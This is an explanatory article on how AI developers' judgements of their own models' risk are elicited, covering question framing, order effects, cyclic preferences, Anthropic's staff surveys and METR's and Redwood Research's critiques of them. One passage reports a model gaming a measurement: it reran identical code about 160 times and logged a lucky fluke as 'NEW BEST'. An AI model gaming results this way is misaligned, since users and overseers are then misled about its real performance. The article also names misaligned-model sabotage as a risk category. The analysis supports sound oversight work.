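# How AI developers' judgements about the risk of their own models are elicited, and how question order, framing and cyclic preferences affect them

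## Why developers are asked to judge the risk of their own models

Before a company releases an advanced AI model, it has to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release or needs stronger safeguards first. Some of the evidence comes from tests, and some can come from the people who built the model. For example, a safety team asks engineers and researchers whether the model could do the work of a junior colleague, or whether it is riskier than the previous model, and the company uses the answers in its decision. Elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining a person's judgement and recording it in a form such as a choice, a score or a probability.

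Psychologists and survey researchers have long known that people's answers can change with the order of the items or the wording of the question, and that people sometimes make comparisons that contradict one another. Little is known about how much this happens when AI developers judge the risk of their own models.

### Why companies use judgement at all

The simplest reason is that benchmarks become less informative as models improve. A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of tasks, and once a model solves nearly all of them, the score no longer separates it from a stronger model. Researchers call this saturation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR, an outside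 organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated and that the company based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Even a test with room left at the top measures something other than risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and they treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks. Harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well the target defends itself. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, write risk as a product of three terms:

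risk = (how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events) × (the probability that the sequence runs to its end) × (the harm if it does)

A test score covers only part of this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals attempt a certain cyberattack 50 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. A model could double that by raising the success rate to 4%, or by drawing in another 50 attempts a year at the same success rate. A hacking benchmark gives an assessor some information about the first change and almost none about the second. Murray and colleagues ask experts how a given benchmark result would change each of these quantities, so their method involves judgement even where the benchmark works well.

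Aviation regulators can set limits directly on harm. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The AI company frameworks they looked at in 2025 set thresholds on what a model can do, but give no comparable figure for how often harm may follow.

The third difficulty is that nobody can check estimates of catastrophic AI risk against past catastrophes, as an insurer can check a flood model against past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the events AI risk models describe have not occurred, and that waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. Near misses could supply some of the missing data, but they are poorly recorded. Biological weapons are a partial exception because, as Murray and colleagues note, the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit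 on the risk.

Older industries faced a similar problem and turned to experts. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, whose analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. Where there is little data, nuclear engineers commonly get these probabilities through expert elicitation. This approach only partly carries over to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor may fail, but nobody can draw up such a list for a general-purpose AI model, because it works in open-ended settings.

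Jackson and colleagues are wary of the growing reliance on elicitation for AI. They see it partly as a way to compensate for weak evaluations, and they warn that it can shift the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgement. They add that experts struggle to give informed answers without earlier data. This limits what a staff survey can supply, because the engineers who fill it in have seen the same saturated tests as their managers, plus whatever they noticed while using the model.

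### Why companies ask the developers

The main argument for asking developers is what they have noticed while using the model. They work with it before the public can, know how the company trained it, and see it fail at ordinary tasks that no benchmark includes. European rules are written on the assumption that developers have this knowledge. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act for general-purpose AI (GPAI). In the text published in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, a company may use a model as a safe point of comparison only if the company has "sufficient visibility" into how the model works and what it can do. A company automatically counts as having that visibility for every model it developed itself.

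There are also few other people to ask. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that useful estimates need experts who know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur, and that such people are rare. Murray and colleagues say they tried language models as estimators because of this shortage.

Developers are better placed to judge some risks than others. When a threshold concerns automating AI research, staff at an AI company are the experts, because the question is about their own jobs. They don't have this advantage when judging whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen. Anthropic gave its knowledge of AI research as a reason for treating that field as an early proxy for automation elsewhere. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR also doubted that staff can judge the upper limits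 of a model they have not used for long, so early access helps less if it lasts only a few days.

Developers are also unusual experts because they have a stake in the answer. The Code's glossary counts an evaluator as "independent external" only if the evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, which rules out employees. Many employees own shares in the company and most want their work released, which could bias them toward judging a model safe. But pride in a model could also lead them to overstate what it can do, and some may hold strong views on the dangers of AI and overstate its capabilities in the hope of slowing AI development.

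They also usually know the possible consequences of their answer. Under the Code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so an engineer who answers "yes, it crosses the line" knows that this may lead to a delay or costly safeguards. An outside expert answering an academic survey doesn't face such consequences. The pool of respondents is also small, and its members work together, so sixteen answers may provide less information than sixteen independent ones would.

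Staff may still disagree about risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a later risk report, in which the company's decision to raise a risk level was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The Code's drafters evidently thought silence was more dangerous than disagreement, because their signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys which find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns.

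### An example with three models

Suppose a team has built three models, A, B and C, and a manager wants to know how risky each one is. She can ask the question in several ways.

With a forced choice, each engineer sees two models at a time and must pick the riskier one, without the option of answering "equal" or "don't know". Three models make three pairs (A and B, B and C, A and C), and n models make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten models would need 45 questions. With a rating, each engineer places every model separately on a scale of numbers, such as 0 to 10, or words, such as "low" and "very low". With a ranking, each engineer puts all three models in order from most to least risky.

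Ratings show the size of the gaps between items, which rankings leave out. An engineer who rates A at 2, B at 3 and C at 9 would rank them C, B, A. A colleague who rates them 2, 3 and 4 would give the same ranking, despite seeing a much smaller gap between B and C.

Four things can then go wrong, or at least need checking.

An order effect is a change in answers caused only by the order in which the items, questions or evidence appear. For example, if engineers give B a 3 just after rating C, but similar engineers give it a 5 just after rating A, the order has changed the rating even though B is the same.

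A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by a question's wording, units or answer options, when the question is still about the same thing. The manager might ask for the chance that model B contributes to a serious incident within a year, and be told 2%. If she asked instead for the chance that it doesn't, she might be told 95%, which implies a risk of 5%.

A cyclic judgement, or circular triad, occurs when an engineer judges A riskier than B, B riskier than C, and C riskier than A. No ranking can fit all three answers, because they violate transitivity. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) defines transitivity for three options as the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Forced choices can reveal a cycle, but a single set of numerical ratings cannot, because numbers can always be ranked, apart from ties. The absence of a cycle in her ratings therefore does not prove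 that the engineer's underlying view is consistent. She may have been thinking about hacking when she compared A with B and about biology when she compared B with C, and ratings would not reveal that.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated engineer gives a 20% chance to each of fifty different events, about ten of them should happen. A single event cannot show whether she is calibrated, so it is hard to check her calibration when she judges the risk of a catastrophe that may never happen.

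### Absolute and comparative questions

"Does model C cross the threshold?" is an absolute question because it compares one model with a fixed standard, whereas "Is C riskier than B?" is comparative. The manager needs to distinguish the two, since answering one may not answer the other. Even if the whole team agrees that C is riskier than B and B is riskier than A, all three models may be acceptable, or none of them.

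Comparisons still have a practical advantage, because two people can use a 0-to-10 scale quite differently yet agree on which of two items is worse. *UI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI tools that design apps, used paired comparison for this reason, after absolute ratings proved noisy. Its judges were designers comparing visual work, which is much easier to inspect than risk.

The EU Code contains both kinds of question. According to the European Commission, its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The basic test is absolute. For each risk, a company normally sets measurable tiers defined by what the model can do, including at least one that the model must not have reached. The company also estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, either in words ("moderate" or "critical") or in figures.

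The comparative test is in Appendix 2. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" with regard to a particular risk if three conditions hold:

- The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
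- There are no known differences between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

Benchmarks can mostly determine whether the second condition is met. The first and third depend on what somebody at the company foresees or has grounds to believe, and the Code doesn't specify how the company should find that out from its staff. It does require a safety margin for uncertainty in the second and third conditions. The glossary adds that comparisons refer to a single version of each model, which matters because versions of the same model can have very different safeguards.

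A company whose model passes need not bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk before release, give such evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. A talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of Anthropic training a large model, Opus, together with two smaller ones, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it may be able to use the clause for Sonnet.

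When a company approves each model by comparison with an earlier one, small increases can add up. Suppose a gain of one benchmark point counts as negligible and each new model is compared with the one before. After ten such steps, the company has approved a model ten points above the first without ever finding a material difference. The Code seems to block this, because the company must normally have completed the full risk assessment for the reference model. A model for which it skipped parts of the assessment doesn't meet that requirement. Models already on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as references without the full assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. However, few new frontier models are likely to score no higher than these older ones. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months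 to find another or complete every part of the assessment it skipped.

Company policies use comparisons between models mainly to trigger more work. Anthropic committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a similar clause. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how this affects the risk, according to an online summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*. Someone has to decide what counts as "clearly" or "significantly". A later revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026.

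That policy also considers marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists, for instance because competitors sell similar models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that if a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the company's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The extra scrutiny makes sense because a model may add little risk to a situation that is already very dangerous, and an answer based only on marginal risk would make it look harmless.

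Developers also compare models with one another when tests are incomplete. The risk report that The Next Web covered includes an internal system, "Model 2", which had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic called it somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model and put the difference at roughly 1.5 points on the company's own capability index, with wide error bars.

### What evidence there is

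No published experiment appears to have tested whether question order affects developers' judgements of their own models, or whether those judgements are cyclic. Most of the direct evidence on developers comes from Anthropic's staff surveys and METR's review of them. This evidence can reveal weaknesses in a questionnaire, but it cannot be used to measure how much a different order or wording would have changed the answers.

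The closest research is on other people who assess AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, that asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts judged risks from AI in general, and no release decision depended on their answers. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a smaller survey that went through three versions. The first asked for an estimate of every variable in the researchers' risk model, and participants found it hard to reason at that level of detail. The second asked for one judgement of each whole scenario, which overloaded participants and hid the reasons behind their rankings. The third used an intermediate level of detail, and was the only version where nobody complained about that level. This experience is useful for designing a staff survey, though a lack of complaints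 does not show that the answers were accurate.

Less closely related work includes risk elicitation in industries such as nuclear power, the statistics of paired comparison, and experiments on people who rate AI outputs. This work can show that an effect exists and how to measure it, but not how large it is among a few dozen engineers who know the model well and care about the result.

A growing number of studies use language models as respondents, but their results are the least transferable to people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the answer options moved a small language model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and describes the equivalent effects in human surveys as generally modest. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that order effects in language models can vary with the model, the release and the instructions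 given beforehand, so a result from one model may not hold for another, let alone for the engineers who build these models.

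## Anthropic's staff surveys and the outside review of them

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy contained a threshold, AI R&D-4, for any model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". To meet it, a model must be able to do the short tasks a junior researcher does in a day and also stay competent over long projects. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, benchmarks could no longer rule out that the model met this threshold, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and the staff survey.

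The survey was one part of a longer process. Anthropic's Takeoff Intel team wrote up the evidence, its Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the write-up, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision.

Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to meet its ASL-3 security standard (AI Safety Level 3, where higher numbers mean stricter protection) and to publish an argument that it had identified and contained the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 protection, and Anthropic's earlier promise to write sabotage reports covered the second requirement. A "yes" in the survey would therefore have required little beyond what the company had already done or promised, so respondents who knew this had less reason to bias their answers toward "no".

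### The Opus 4.6 survey step by step

Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. Its earlier surveys had focused on "superusers", the people who get the most out of the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains that this survey deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance jobs, to make the group more representative. Some of the respondents' experience was with versions of the model before the final one.

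The main question was whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an L4, Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it run code, keep notes and work through a long task. The lowest answer a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

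Before they reached the question, respondents also saw the survey's title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and a bold opening statement that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. The question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Anthropic reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They said it had "raw power" but not enough taste, and that it was weak at revising a plan when new information arrived.

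Survey respondents also compared the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 with the previous step, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Nobody thought the newer step was larger. This supports the view that progress was not speeding up but, like any comparison between models, it doesn't show how far Opus 4.6 was from the threshold.

The main weakness is that the answer options are too broad. All sixteen respondents would tick "Unlikely" whether they privately put the chance at 1% or at 45%, and Anthropic would publish the same sentence in both cases. Yet a company has good reason to prepare for the threshold if its entire staff say 45%, and can probably wait for the next model if they say 1%.

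The difference grows when a company repeats the survey. Say all sixteen respondents tick the same box for each of four successive models. If each model's true chance of being able to replace a junior researcher was 1%, and the four cases were independent, the chance that at least one could do so is about 4%. If each model's true chance was 45%, it is about 91%. The survey results would be identical in both cases.

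A single threshold at 50% is enough to show whether staff thought replacement more likely than not, but Anthropic used the result to support a much stronger claim, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

Unanimity among sixteen people also does not rule out disagreement in the rest of the company. If 17% of all technical staff thought the model would meet the threshold, a random sample of sixteen would still include none of them about one time in twenty. Anthropic's sample was not random, so its result is weaker evidence of agreement than this calculation suggests.

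The sixteen responses were not unanimous at first. Five people initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant. Four ended up below 50%, but the fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a negative one.

The risk report also left out the word "modest" when it described the survey question, which had asked about modest scaffolding improvements. This matters because, according to Anthropic, some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already replace a junior researcher if it had powerful enough scaffolding. They could honestly have answered "unlikely" to the survey's question and "likely" to the report's version of it. Some evidence supported their view. In one test of making code run faster, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's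 performance.

### METR's objections

METR reviewed the part of the risk report on automated research. It graded each objection by how much it threatened the report's main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue introduced meaningful uncertainty about a claim but did not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue was likely to overturn it.

| METR's objection | Severity |
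|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poorly calibrated about AI's effects on their own work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| The report gives no explicit argument that AI research is an early proxy for other fields | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant (original review only) |
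| The title, opening statement and table label may encourage low answers | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| The report left out the word "modest" | Minor (original review only) |

METR's doubt about calibration came from its own trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. Either change would separate respondents who mean 1% from those who mean 45%. But the doubt about calibration is a more fundamental objection than the one about answer options, because a finer scale helps only if respondents can use it. If staff can't tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance, sixteen answers of "<1%" are still weak support for a claim of very low risk.

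The objection about acceleration concerns what the survey asked, not how it asked it. By the time of the risk report, Anthropic had adopted version 3.0 of its policy, in which the capability of concern is to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. The survey was written for the older threshold and still asked whether the model could replace one entry-level researcher. A "no" rules out full automation, because a model that can't replace one junior researcher can't replace a whole team, but it doesn't rule out dramatic acceleration. METR gave the example of AI systems that write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people choose the direction of research. Such systems could make progress much faster without replacing any researcher.

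METR thought it acceptable to tell staff what the survey was for, but it objected to some of the framing. It said the title and opening might make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled ASL-4 out, and that a table label about capabilities "we don't expect to see" might anchor them on a low estimate. Both effects are plausible, but nobody tested for them by giving a second group of staff a neutral version. The opening mentioned ruling ASL-4 in as well as out, so it was more balanced than the label.

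METR asked for finer-grained answers, neutral wording, a larger sample and a clearer account of what access each participant had to the model and for how long. It also wanted other kinds of evidence that might give earlier warning, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on AI research.

### Why METR still agreed with the conclusion

METR called none of its objections critical, and it agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it did not base this view on the survey. It said it would probably disagree with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report.

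METR relied instead on outside evidence, which included its own tests of the model and the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared further material, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this material useful but still thought it needed the outside evidence.

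In the severity column, METR graded each objection by its effect on a conclusion that it already had separate grounds to accept. METR said that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and would have classed some issues as critical if the answers fell short. A rating of "significant" therefore understates METR's doubts about what the survey could prove. METR wrote in its summary that the survey results give "little evidence about the level of overall risk".

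The best outside evidence, months of uneventful public use, also came too late to inform the release decision. It can reassure a reviewer in April, but a company deciding in February whether to release a model has only its tests, its staff and whatever outsiders could learn before the launch. A company that never releases a model to the public never gets this evidence.

### The terms of the review

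METR began its official review on March 6, 2026. It discussed the non-public material with Anthropic in a shared Slack channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two finished versions on April 27. In the original version, METR assessed the risk report as it then stood. In the updated version, it assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections, and so dropped its complaints about the missing answer and the word "modest". METR (2026) published both versions on May 8 and advised readers to use the original.

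Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's reviews before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR could say publicly if Anthropic had removed anything, and it reported that Anthropic had removed nothing. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR said this was because the process was still in its pilot phase, and that it wanted future checks to cover redactions only. METR was free throughout to tell people that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would not have been entirely secret.

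Anthropic didn't block a review that called its evidence inadequate, which is some evidence that it didn't use its veto to suppress criticism. The veto could still have influenced the review's tone or which arguments were emphasized, and readers can't tell from the finished text whether it did.

Companies had less control under a later arrangement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several companies. METR says that the participants had no right to approve the industry-level publication, and that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

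Outside review has not become a regular part of Anthropic's reports. The company published another risk report in August 2026, covering events up to July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

### The Mythos Preview survey

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected partners, to defend software against attack. The company described the model as a striking leap over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Anthropic's tests of AI research tasks no longer provided any evidence that the model was below the threshold.

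Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a survey of 18 staff. One respondent thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it did not do so.

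The published results rose from none of 16 staff to five of 18, but the rise comes from Anthropic's follow-up rather than from a change in what staff first answered. Five of the 16 had also picked a higher answer for Opus 4.6 before Anthropic spoke to them, so the share on first answers went from 31% to 28%. Anthropic did not publish the full wording of the second survey, so the two surveys may have differed in other ways. With so few people, even a real change of opinion would be hard to detect.

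It is still odd that a much stronger model got about the same first answers. Perhaps staff had learned more about what an L4's job involves and so judged the new model by a higher standard. The two groups may also have contained different people, or the question may be too vague for the answers to reflect the improvement. The published figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

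The results do allow a rough estimate of the average probability. If the one respondent who saw a replacement already is counted as 100%, the four as 50%, and the other thirteen as 0%, the average is about 17%. If the thirteen are counted as 49% instead, it is about 52%. Anthropic wrote that the results were "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a drop-in L4. That is true, but an average anywhere between 17% and 52% is also consistent with a fairly high chance that it soon would be.

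Anthropic had little time to apply METR's advice to this survey, because METR sent its list of disagreements only 13 days before the card appeared, and Anthropic may have surveyed its staff before then. The sample grew by two people, and Anthropic still did not publish how the answers below 50% were distributed.

The survey also mattered less than it had for Opus 4.6. Version 3.1 of the policy defines the threshold as either the ability to replace *all* of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automated research that dramatically accelerates AI progress, such as by doubling it. Anthropic's main stated reason for thinking Mythos Preview fell short was a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. The company admitted that the basis for such a judgement is hard to show to others.

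Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one case, a user asked the model to make a program faster. After finishing its real improvements, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one fluke as "NEW BEST". Outsiders can assess an example like this for themselves, which they can't do with a survey answer. But Anthropic looked for failures, so the examples don't show how often the model succeeds.

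Anthropic also relied on employees' judgement to explain why its index of model capabilities had started to rise faster. The rate of increase had grown by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the company began the comparison. Anthropic attributed the advances behind this to human research, and interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had not given them significant help. It called the interviews its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly.

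Some employees had made the opposite claim. In the first weeks of internal use, there were several reports that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic looked into them, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people first thought, or of a different kind. In some of the apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a human's idea. Such checks on what developers say about their own model are rare, and this one suggests that first impressions can be too high. Anthropic acknowledged that it looked only into claims that the model had done something impressive. It would therefore not have noticed staff who underrated the model.

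### The claim of a fourfold productivity gain

Another survey result in the Mythos Preview card drew more attention from outside researchers. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around four. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so answers of 2 and 8 give 4, while their ordinary average is 5. Researchers often use the geometric mean for ratios because a few huge answers distort it less.

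For Opus 4.6, the 16 respondents had reported gains of between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, which is equivalent to being between 1.3 and 8 times as productive, with a median of 2. This median is not directly comparable with the other model's geometric mean, because they are different statistics and the two groups of staff may have had different ideas of what they were measuring. The figures therefore don't establish that productivity doubled between the two models.

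Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes the second problem its main complaint. Redwood Research is an organisation that studies AI safety, and its article points out that "productivity uplift" has several possible meanings:

- *Serial labour acceleration* is how many times faster every employee would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off.
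- *Parallel labour acceleration* is how many times larger the company's staff would have to be, again without AI. This is worth much less for the same number, because many projects can't go faster just by adding people.
- *Current work acceleration* is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- *Fraction of work done by AI* could mean, for example, the share of lines of code that the model wrote.

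Suppose an engineer used the model last week to build a dozen charts that she would never have made by hand. Doing all of last week's work without AI would have taken her four weeks, so her current work acceleration is 4. But if she lost the model, she would skip most of the charts. Working 1.5 times as fast might make up for the loss, so her serial labour acceleration could be 1.5. She could honestly put either figure in the survey.

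The distinction matters because only some of these figures say much about how fast AI is improving. Redwood Research works out what would follow if Anthropic really had a serial labour acceleration of 4. It assumes that progress in algorithms depends on the speed of labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

progress in algorithms = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

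With labour four times as fast and computing power unchanged, this gives about 2.15. Redwood then assumes that better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, account for the rest. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times the normal rate.

That is close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as dramatic acceleration. On the same assumptions, staff would need to work about 5.3 times as fast to produce a doubling, or around 8 times as fast according to Redwood's reading of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic also concluded that its fourfold gain meant less than a doubling, since compute limits how many ideas researchers can test. But it estimated that a doubling would take a gain of around 40 times, roughly ten times what it had observed.

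Most of this gap could come from the exponent. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. At 0.7, a fourfold speed-up gives 2.1 times the normal rate of progress, which is already past Anthropic's threshold. At 0.3, it gives only 1.3 times the normal rate, and staff would have to work about 21 times as fast to double progress. The formula gives Anthropic's figure of 40 if the exponent is about 0.25, just below Redwood's range. Anthropic may have used a different formula altogether, and Redwood trusts its own only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. Still, the two sides could accept the same survey answers and disagree about the risk, because they disagree about how much a shortage of computing power slows research.

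Redwood doubts that the fourfold figure is a serial labour acceleration. Its own low-confidence guess for that acceleration is a factor of about 1.55, and it believes that well-informed people at Anthropic would give a number closer to 1.5 than 4. If that is right, the survey mainly recorded a general impression of usefulness. Anthropic commented that the result was "consistent with our own internal experience of the model", which could refer to either serial labour acceleration or general usefulness.

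The article calls on Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and to say if the survey was quick. According to the article, it would be better for an outside organisation to question staff in the same way at every AI company. The article described the Mythos Preview figure as roughly the only direct public evidence of how much the model was speeding up research.

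METR asked for more respondents, which would make the results less dependent on a few individuals. Redwood would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about forecasting, even if they are not typical of the company. Anthropic had instead broadened its sample with Opus 4.6, when it extended its survey beyond superusers. A broad sample is better for finding out how the model performs across different jobs, but for a question as technical as serial labour acceleration, five people who understand it may be more useful than fifty who each interpret it differently.

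### Risk labels as ratings over time

Anthropic also rates the risk of its models in words. These labels come from the company's own assessment process rather than a staff vote, but they are still a developer's ratings of its own models, and they can be compared over time.

| Type of risk | Anthropic, February 2026 (mainly Opus 4.6) | Anthropic, April 2026 (Mythos Preview) |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
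| Automated research | Very low | Threshold not crossed, but less confidence than for any prior model |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The labels hardly changed, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable. They describe the risk that remains after safeguards, so a more capable model with better safeguards could deserve the same label. For known weapons, for example, Anthropic said it had applied improved filters to the new model.

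In the sabotage row, Anthropic thought the risk had gone up, but the new level was still "very low", so it had to add a comparison with earlier models to record the increase. Someone who saw only the two labels might even think the risk had fallen, since "very low" sounds safer than "very low but not negligible". The summaries don't give probabilities for these labels, so readers can't tell how large the increase was or how much further the risk could rise before the label became "low".

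For automated research, Anthropic described the change as a loss of confidence that the model was below the threshold. Such confidence can fall because a model is closer to the threshold or because the tests have become less informative. Both applied to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's wording doesn't distinguish between them.

In a separate review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with the risk label of "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. As in its review of the staff survey, METR based some of its confidence on the weeks of public use that had already passed without a major incident. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners, so outsiders had much less public experience against which to check its risk labels.

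## What forced choice, rating and ranking each record

Anthropic described the sabotage risk of both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as "very low", although it thought Mythos Preview's was higher. A forced choice between the two models would have recorded that difference in one answer, but not that Anthropic thought both risks were small. The common formats differ in how many answers they need and what those answers leave out.

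| Format | Answers needed for n items | What the answers record | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | The riskier item in each pair | Indifference, distances, absolute level |
| Rating | n | A level for each item | Differences smaller than one step of the scale |
| Ranking | One complete order | Every item's position | Distances, absolute level, cycles |
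| Best-worst choice | Two picks per small group | The most and least risky item in each group | The order of the items in between, distances, absolute level |

### Forced choice

The number of questions grows much faster than the number of models. Comparing every pair takes 15 questions for six models, 105 for 15 models and 1,225 for 50. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives two reasons why researchers accept the extra questions. People find it easier to compare two things than to rank a long list, and a comparison can separate items that would fall into the same category on a rating scale.

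Cattelan's main example shows how forced choice can hide indifference. Researchers asked 303 students in Vienna which of two foreign universities they would rather visit, for all 15 pairs of six universities, and let them answer "no preference". Between London and Stockholm, only 19 students had no preference. Between Milan and Barcelona, 104 chose Milan, 132 chose Barcelona and 67, more than a fifth, had no preference. If those 67 had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the result would have been about 55% to 45% for Barcelona, and readers couldn't have told that any of the students were indifferent.

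Whether ties counted as a separate answer made little difference to the overall scale. London came out 0.998 units above Stockholm when they did, and 0.982 units above when Cattelan split them evenly between the two universities. But ties can matter for a safety decision. The EU Code lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, so an engineer who sees no difference between the two is giving evidence that the new model passes. A forced choice would make about half of such engineers call the new model riskier.

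A question can also allow degrees, such as "much riskier" and "slightly riskier". This recovers some of the lost information, but, as with rating scales, some people use only a few of the available answers.

Forced choices record no absolute level, as Cattelan points out, so researchers cannot combine two sets of comparisons unless the sets share at least one item. If staff compare models A, B and C in spring and models D, E and F in autumn, nobody can tell from their answers whether D is riskier than A. Including model C again in autumn would connect the two sets.

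### Rating

A rating requires only one answer per item, and that answer has meaning on its own. An engineer who rates a model's risk at 9 out of 10 is saying that the model is dangerous, whatever else is on the list. The drawback is that she can give every item a 9.

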